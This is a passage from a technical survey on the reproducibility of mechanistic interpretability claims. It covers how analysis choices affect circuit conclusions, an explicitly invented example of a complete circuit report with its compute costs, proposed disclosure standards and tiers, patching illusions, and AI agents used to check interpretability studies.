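The figure comes from one small model and one task. As of August 2026, Mahale had registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160M with a smaller grid but had not yet run it. The search methods were also closely related, since they all estimate edge importance from gradients.

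Mahale chose the program that turns circuits into conclusions, and the flip rate depends on that choice. When the boundaries between size classes were changed, the rate stayed between 70% and 77%, but removing size from the conclusion lowered it to 57%. The simplest version, with only two possible conclusions, still had a flip rate of 39.5%.

The flip rate also depends on which specifications the grid includes. Each ablation operator that uses corrupted prompts appears four times as often as one that does not, because there are four types of corrupted prompt. Discarding specifications raised the share that use comprehensiveness from 25% in the original design to 52%. A flip rate therefore describes one grid and is not the probability that two analysts would disagree, since analysts do not choose their settings at random from a list.

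Adding a method to the grid would lower the flip rate if its results mostly matched the most common conclusion. The figure is therefore not necessarily a lower bound, though Mahale calls it one because the grid leaves out some defensible methods, such as optimal ablation.

A company could make its evidence look stable by declaring a narrow set of analysis choices. Authors who report a flip rate should therefore list every option, the reason for including it, and the number of specifications discarded under it.

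### Choosing settings that favour a method

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested how much researchers could change a comparison by picking favourable settings. They studied methods that explain an image classifier's decision by highlighting pixels. The usual test removes pixels in order of claimed importance and tracks how fast the classifier's confidence falls. A lower score means a faster fall and a better explanation.

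On images of handwritten digits, the Saliency method scored better than the LRP method (20.23 against 25.19, where lower is better) when the researchers replaced pixels with random noise. When they blurred the pixels instead, LRP scored better (19.31 against 22.96). Both replacements are common in published work.

The researchers then searched 18 combinations of ordinary settings for those that most favoured a chosen method. On a set of chest X-rays, they could make any of the three tested methods come first. The settings that made LRP win roughly doubled its score, from 21.31 to 43.53, but made the other two even worse, which the ranking alone would not show.

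Manipulation did not always work. On ImageNet, Saliency ranked first under the default settings and after all three attempts at manipulation. But it had the worst average rank across the full set of combinations, so even a result that withstands several attempts to manipulate it may not be typical.

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose reporting this average rank, which makes it harder to select a favourable setting. The average requires much more computation, and whoever chooses the list of settings can still influence the result. It also hides which settings matter. Linde and colleagues raise the same objection to counting estimates.

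Metrics can also be manipulated. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) studied comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two of the four metrics in Mahale's grid, for explanations that highlight words. Both metrics test the model on text with words removed, which looks different from ordinary text. The researchers added a detector that recognised such text and changed the model's confidence, leaving its normal predictions and explanations intact. For one explanation method on film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Even randomly highlighted words reached 0.65, higher than any of the real methods had scored before manipulation. This shows that a high score can come without a better explanation, but it required tampering with the model, so it does not suggest that ordinary circuit scores are inflated.

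### The same problem in genomics

Biologists use interpretability methods to find which parts of a DNA sequence a model relies on. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) used a language model to survey 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 for a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*. They found that 86% used a single interpretability method, and most reported only one to three successful examples. Fewer than 3% checked an interpretation with a laboratory experiment.

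The paper then applied five methods to three DNA models that predict where certain proteins bind. For every pair of methods, the average rank correlation between importance scores was below 0.4. For the 20 most important positions, the highest average Jaccard index for any pair was 0.494. The paper describes this as agreement on fewer than half of the positions, but two sets of 20 with that index share about 13, or roughly two-thirds.

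Experiments have located many of the binding sites, so this study, unlike most circuit studies, could compare the explanations with known answers. All five methods did reasonably well for a protein with a long, distinctive binding pattern. For two proteins whose sites lie in regions with an unusual chemical composition, all five almost always highlighted the wrong place, so comparing the methods would not have revealed one to trust.

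Zhou, Huang and Li recommend using at least three methods of different types, including random baselines, and reporting results for every test case instead of selected examples. They advise stopping before paying for laboratory work if the methods disagree strongly. Even when the methods agree, Zhou et al. recommend testing whether the highlighted positions affect the model's prediction and, if resources allow, running experiments on a representative sample that includes positions the methods rated as unimportant.

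## A complete report, its cost and what it cannot show

A complete report combines the five items and limits its claim to what they support together. The following example is invented, including the model and every number. Some researchers study how Model M, a 1-billion-parameter language model, predicts a closing bracket. After "print(items[3" the next bracket should be square, and after "print(items(3" it should be round. They want to claim that a circuit of 300 edges determines which bracket the model predicts.

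### An invented report

The patching protocol comes first, because every later number depends on it.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Attention heads, with separate query, key and value inputs, and MLPs |
| Component type | Edges |
| Replacement value | The mean at each position over 500 corrupted prompts, the value from the matched corrupted prompt, or zero |
| Token positions | All |
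| Direction and set | Clean run, ablating everything outside the circuit |
| Inputs | Pairs of 30-token prompts that differ in one bracket: for each dataset, 500 to find the circuit and 500 others, all answered correctly by the model, to test it |
| Output metric | Logit of the right bracket minus logit of the wrong one |
| Averaging | Ratio of means, with the fully ablated model as the baseline |
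| Measurement | Gradient-based estimates (EAP-IG) to rank edges, exact interventions to score circuits |

The ablation curves for Python show faithfulness in percent, with an uncertainty of about 3 points. The researchers ranked the edges once and used that ranking for all three schemes.

| Scheme (invented) | 100 edges | 300 edges | 1,000 edges | 3,000 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 52 | 86 | 93 | 97 |
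| Resample | 47 | 83 | 92 | 97 |
| Zero | 3 | 11 | 38 | 74 |
| Random edges, highest of the three schemes | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

They then searched for separate 300-edge circuits for JavaScript and for mathematical text, and compared them with the Python circuit under mean ablation. The last row is the null baseline, an average over circuits that the same method found for three unrelated tasks.

| Dataset (invented) | Faithfulness of its own circuit | Faithfulness of the Python circuit | Edge overlap with the Python circuit | Transfer from Python | Transfer to Python | Model errors that the Python circuit reproduces |
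|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 86% | 86% | – | – | – | 12 of 30 |
| JavaScript | 87% | 84% | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 14 of 35 |
| Mathematical text | 85% | 32% | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 5 of 60 |
| Unrelated tasks | – | – | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | – |

Repeated searches on bootstrap samples of the Python prompts had an average overlap of 0.55, so the 0.41 for JavaScript is not far below the overlap between searches on a single dataset.

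To estimate the replication rate, the researchers trained five more copies of the model from new seeds. They had decided beforehand to count a copy as a replication if it had a Python circuit of at most 300 edges with a faithfulness of 80% or more under mean ablation, and a head in that circuit attended mainly to the last unclosed bracket. All five copies qualified, with faithfulness scores of 88%, 86%, 85%, 83% and 81%. At 95% confidence, the true replication rate is at least 55%.

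Together these results permit this claim: "In Model M, 300 edges are enough for the model to choose between round and square closing brackets in Python and JavaScript when the other edges take mean or resampled values. Most copies trained from other seeds have a comparable circuit for Python."

The researchers cannot say that the model needs these edges, because they never removed them from the intact model. They also cannot say that the edges perform the whole task. Zero ablation leaves only 11%, so the circuit probably relies on information that is the same on every prompt, such as a signal that a bracket comes next. The circuit reproduces only 40% of the model's errors on code, so it doesn't explain those errors well.

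### How the wording changes when an item fails

| Failure (invented) | Claim that remains |
|---|---|
| Protocol: the researchers do not say which values they substituted or which edges they ablated | "Some edges in Model M affect its choice of bracket." Readers cannot interpret the percentages. |
| Curves: the resample score at 300 edges is 35% | The claim holds only "when the other edges take their mean values". |
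| Null baseline: circuits for unrelated tasks transfer to Python at 0.90 | "These 300 edges are enough, but so are circuits found for unrelated tasks." The edges may have no special connection to brackets. |
| Seeds: two of the five copies qualify | "Two of five retrained copies have a comparable circuit" replaces "most copies". |
| Datasets: the Python circuit scores 32% on JavaScript | The claim covers Python only. |

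Except for a missing protocol, each failure narrows the claim the experiment can support but doesn't make the experiment worthless. Joshi and colleagues' seven-item checklist gives authors the same choice: if a claim needs stronger causal evidence than the method provides, they can add experiments or weaken the verb. Under the checklist's coding rules, activation patching supports "is sufficient for" and "mediates", but not "performs" or "the circuit", which can imply that no other circuit would work.

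### Counting the runs

A full crossing of the invented study would cover three schemes, three datasets, six models and 100 bootstrap samples:

$$3 \times 3 \times 6 \times 100 = 5{,}400 \text{ circuit searches}$$

If each search took two minutes on one GPU, they would take 180 hours. The researchers can cut most of this.

| Design | Searches | What the cut loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full crossing | 5,400 | – |
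| Save each prompt's edge scores and average them again for each bootstrap sample | 54 | Nothing, if the method averages over prompts |
| Rank edges once and test that ranking under every scheme | 18 | Whether each scheme would find a different circuit |
| Test the retrained copies on Python only | 8 | Whether replication depends on the dataset |

The largest saving costs almost nothing. A bootstrap sample only changes how often each prompt counts. If prompt $i$ appears $w_i$ times in a sample of $n$ prompts and $S_i(e)$ is its score for edge $e$, the new score is

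$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,S_i(e)$$

which requires no further run of the model. For GPT-2 small, 500 prompts and 32,491 edges give about 16 million numbers to store. The shortcut works for EAP-IG but not for searches such as ACDC, which remove edges one at a time and have to start again for each sample.

Three more searches for the null baseline bring the total to 11, or 22 minutes. The scores in the curves need more runs. Three schemes at four sizes give 12 points, and 20 random circuits for each point add 240 evaluations. At 500 prompts each, these 252 evaluations require 126,000 runs of the model. Using five random circuits per point reduces this to 36,000.

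Training the copies takes far more compute than analysing them. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. On GPUs that each run $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, this takes 1,250 GPU-hours per copy, or 6,250 for five.

Researchers who are short of compute should therefore drop the retrained copies first and limit the claim to Model M, or study a smaller model that has already been trained with several seeds. A second ablation scheme and a second dataset take little enough compute to keep. Interactions between choices contributed to Mahale's 73% flip rate, and the smaller designs can miss them, so it is worth running a few of the 46 combinations that the smallest design skips, chosen at random.

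### What existing proposals require

Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms of published work at any time. They deliberately avoid a fixed list of requirements. Researchers would instead debate guidelines on the platform, cite experiments for or against each one, and revise them as evidence accumulates. The proposal also includes software that records which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on and warns people following a claim when one of its assumptions fails.

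Their motivating case is two peer-reviewed papers that explained the same mechanism in contradictory ways. A third paper later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. A stated protocol could have exposed those differences earlier.

Lin and Liu, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, address a different gap. An identification assumption is a condition that has to hold before a measured effect supports a causal conclusion. They would require authors to do five things:

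1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the result changes if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

For activation patching, they name three assumptions: the circuit includes every causal pathway, patching does not activate a normally inactive pathway, and the output metric captures the behaviour. The five items in the invented report provide some evidence about the first assumption, since the circuit's failure to reproduce some errors suggests that it is incomplete, but they provide little about the second.

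Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, part of an online framework for grading interpretability claims, sets out five tiers. To reach a tier, a claim must meet all the conditions for that tier and every tier below it.

| Tier | Main evidence added | Example given |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A defined claim, a testable prediction and a measurement | An SAE feature known only from correlations |
| 2. Causally suggestive | Removing the mechanism changes the behaviour more than removing a random control of the same size | The IOI circuit as first evaluated |
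| 3. Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is sufficient and specific to the behaviour | The greater-than circuit |
| 4. Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree | Induction heads |
| 5. Validated within scope | The role of every component is known, and a new quantitative prediction has come true | Modular addition in a one-layer model |

The invented claim would remain in Tier 1 despite its five completed items, because the researchers tested sufficiency but not necessity. To reach Tier 2, they would have to remove the 300 edges from the intact model and compare the damage with that from removing random edges. For Tier 3, they would also have to show that removing the 300 edges damages unrelated behaviours less.

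The tiers also have gaps. Tier 3 requires consistency across only two of the following three: prompt templates, ablation methods and seeds. A claim can therefore qualify with only one ablation method or only one seed. Tier 3 also includes the greater-than circuit, although it failed all three of the strict tests that Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues devised for circuits.

*How to Audit a Claim*, the Mechanistic Validity framework's procedure for checking a paper, includes rules for downgrading claims. For example, authors who never run the circuit on its own cannot call it a causal mechanism. They must also state the model and checkpoint, the prompts, the ablation method, the point of intervention and the number of seeds, and name what they did not test.

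Barez and colleagues propose formulas as well as principles. One formula measures sensitivity to analysis settings by dividing the difference between the highest and lowest results by the average. For the three invented schemes at 300 edges, this is (86 − 11)/60, or 1.25, but it falls to 0.04 without zero ablation. Like the flip rate, this measure depends on which settings researchers include, and the curves show the same information more clearly.

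### Audits of published papers

Lin and Liu first checked ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. Five supported a causal claim with a score such as faithfulness without separating the score from the assumptions behind it, and three more did so with caveats. Lin and Liu selected the papers to cover several methods, and one person coded all ten, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field.

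They then had two people code 30 papers. Neither coder found a section on assumptions in any of them, and between 19 and 26 papers substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. However, the coders worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not tell whether the main text had a section on assumptions that the abstract did not mention. They also often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed assumptions and 0.43 for whether it substituted a score.

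In a larger pilot study of how papers word their claims, Joshi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, with some human checking, to code 186 claims from 50 papers. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could imply stronger causal evidence than the method provides. The share was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain the wording. The share fell to 47.0% when they stopped counting conventional phrases such as "the circuit".

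That range understates the uncertainty. When eight language models coded the claims with the same instructions, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 42% in this test. The coding rules also treat the common word "encodes" as the strongest kind of causal claim, while the study's own checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. The study is good evidence that researchers lack an agreed vocabulary, but weak evidence about how often they overstate their results. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as a sign that findings are untrustworthy.

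### Effects through a dormant pathway

A patch can change a model's answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when researchers patch a single direction in activation space instead of a whole component. To patch direction $v$ from prompt A into prompt B, they compute

$$a_B' = a_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

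where $a_B$ is the activation on prompt B, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the positions of the two activations along $v$.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first differs between the prompts, but later layers ignore it. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 on both prompts. Let $a_A = (4, 0)$ and $a_B = (0, 0)$, and patch along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Then $p_A = 4/\sqrt{2}$ and $p_B = 0$, so

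$$a_B' = (0, 0) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (2, 2)$$

The second number is now 2, and the answer changes. A researcher might conclude that $v$ carries the information the model uses, although the second number was 0 in both normal runs. Copying the whole activation would give (4, 0) and leave the answer unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the IOI task. They used gradient descent to search for influential directions and found one that appeared to encode the position of a name, although it lies in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. The method can succeed, since they also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests of its role. They think it unlikely that the MLP direction combines two real signals that normally cancel out, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would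 then have to contain such a pair.

If the illusion arises in most such layers, as they argue, it could reappear in every seed and dataset, so the five items offer little protection against it. A better check is to remove the part of $v$ that later layers ignore and patch again. In the example, this leaves only the second number, which is 0 on both prompts, so the effect disappears. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise count tests of alternative pathways among the stronger evidence for a feature's role in a mechanism.

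The invented bracket study patches whole outputs along edges, so it avoids this error. But it still combines activations from different runs, and those combinations may never occur in normal use.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. At least two algorithms do this:

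| Inputs | Algorithm 1: A or B | Algorithm 1: not both | Algorithm 2: A but not B | Algorithm 2: B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first algorithm outputs 1 when both of its intermediate values are 1, and the second does so when either of its intermediate values is 1. They always give the same output, but through different intermediate steps.

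The researchers tested two strategies. When they looked for a circuit first, many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. When they started from candidate algorithms, they changed an intermediate value in each algorithm and the matching activations in the network, then checked whether both gave the same output. They tried only two algorithms, and each matched the network perfectly in more than one place.

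XOR has only four possible inputs and the explanations already fitted all of them, so more prompts would not have solved the problem. Perfect faithfulness therefore cannot establish that an explanation is unique. We can't infer from this result how many explanations fit a circuit in a large language model, where the task and the candidate algorithms are both much richer.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. An engineer who wants to predict or change a model's behaviour may accept any explanation that lets them do so reliably, but a regulator who wants to know how the model reached a decision may not. Authors can meet both needs by naming the rival explanations they considered and describing an experiment that would distinguish them. Mechanistic Validity has a separate verdict, "underdetermined", for claims that the evidence does not separate from their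 rivals.

### Testing methods on known mechanisms

Researchers can test a method on a model whose mechanism they know because they built or compiled it. If the method fails there, its results elsewhere deserve less trust. Success is harder to interpret, since it may depend on how well the test matches the method's assumptions.

Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data made from 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active features per input, but 23.4% with 50. Another method recovered 100% when its assumptions about how often features occur covered the true range, and 3.9% when they did not. Researchers don't know the right settings for a real language model, so a high score in a favourable test is weak evidence of how well a method will work on one. These tests can eliminate poor methods, but they cannot validate a particular circuit in a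 trained model.

### Objections to a minimum report

Small groups have been able to do interpretability research partly because many experiments need little computing power, and a long list of requirements could change that. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a full evaluation under their framework may take too many resources for large studies. This objection is strongest for retraining and much weaker for the rest of the invented report, which needed 11 searches. Exploratory work can also make a smaller claim. A paper that reports an interesting feature with one measurement and a testable prediction belongs in the first Mechanistic Validity tier, and it needs five completed items only if its claims depend on them.

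Numerical thresholds can become targets. If reviewers accept circuits with an overlap above 0.8, the tentative stability threshold from the bootstrap study, authors have a reason to choose a circuit size that reaches it. Tiers do not remove this incentive, because authors can aim for a tier just as easily. Publishing the individual results helps. Because the researchers in the invented report listed all five scores, readers can see that all five copies pass a threshold of 80% but only three pass one of 85%.

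If a large model has been trained only once, authors can write "not tested" under replication and limit the claim to that model. Trott points out that nobody has defined a representative sample of language models, so even 50 seeds of one architecture trained on one dataset represent only models of that kind. Lan and colleagues leave open how to verify claims about the largest models, where exhaustive testing costs too much.

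The case against early standards is that researchers still disagree about good practice, so a premature rule could entrench a mistake. Lan and colleagues partly agree. They think the field benefited from its informal beginnings, and they would not trust an auditing system until people had tested it in practice. They prefer minimal, revisable requirements, an approach that suits rules about disclosure better than rules about method, since even a carefully built benchmark such as MIB has disputed metrics.

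Authors might also fill in such a report mechanically. Lin and Liu suggest that reviewers look for specific assumptions and tests instead of only checking that the section exists. That takes time and expertise, which are also scarce.

### Checking by AI agents

AI agents could take over some of this work. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a system that reads an interpretability study, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results and tests whether they extend to new data or models. They applied it to 30 studies: ten replications and ten open-ended projects by AI agents, and ten repositories written by people.

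The system agreed with human evaluators on more than 80% of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 failures that the humans had found and reported 51 more. When it could not run code, agreement fell to about 45%. More than 90% of the studies had at least one problem with reproducibility, often a missing package or mismatched data shapes. One study reported a score of 0.66 for a circuit, but the rerun gave 0.72 because the original had used only some of the examples.

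The human evaluations took an average of 2.2 hours per study, so automation could save a lot of time. But the evidence is limited because three of the paper's authors did the evaluations, with only one assessing each study. The system ran three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, which catches more real problems but also produces more false alarms.

Reproducing a published result is also a poor test of whether an agent can interpret a model. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six known circuits and asked it to work out what each component did. Its answers often matched the published explanations, but this was weaker evidence that it could interpret the circuits than it seemed.

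- Claude could list the heads of the IOI circuit and their functions from memory, without running any experiments.
- On a less familiar task, it could guess an algorithm close to the published one.
- Some published labels were doubtful. One "previous-token head" gave the previous token the most attention in only 42% of cases on ordinary text.
- The agent used an average of 14 tool calls per component, yet did no better than a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered once.

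To test whether the agent used the experimental results, the researchers mixed them with shuffled ones. Accuracy on IOI fell sharply once the shuffled share exceeded 70%, so memory alone did not produce the answers. Below that level, accuracy barely changed. The agent may have been relying on memory, or it may have still detected the pattern despite the shuffled results.

Haklay and colleagues also tried a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They measured the change for every pair of heads in a circuit and checked whether heads the agent had grouped together were more interchangeable than heads in different groups. On average, the agent's groups did better than random ones but usually worse than those of human experts. The test can show whether the heads in a group behave alike, but not whether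 the group's description is correct.

Newer models should be better at running experiments, but they have also had more chance to memorise published circuits. Anyone who uses an agent to check a paper should therefore include prompts, models or circuits that are not in the literature. They should also keep the code and outputs so that a person can repeat the check.
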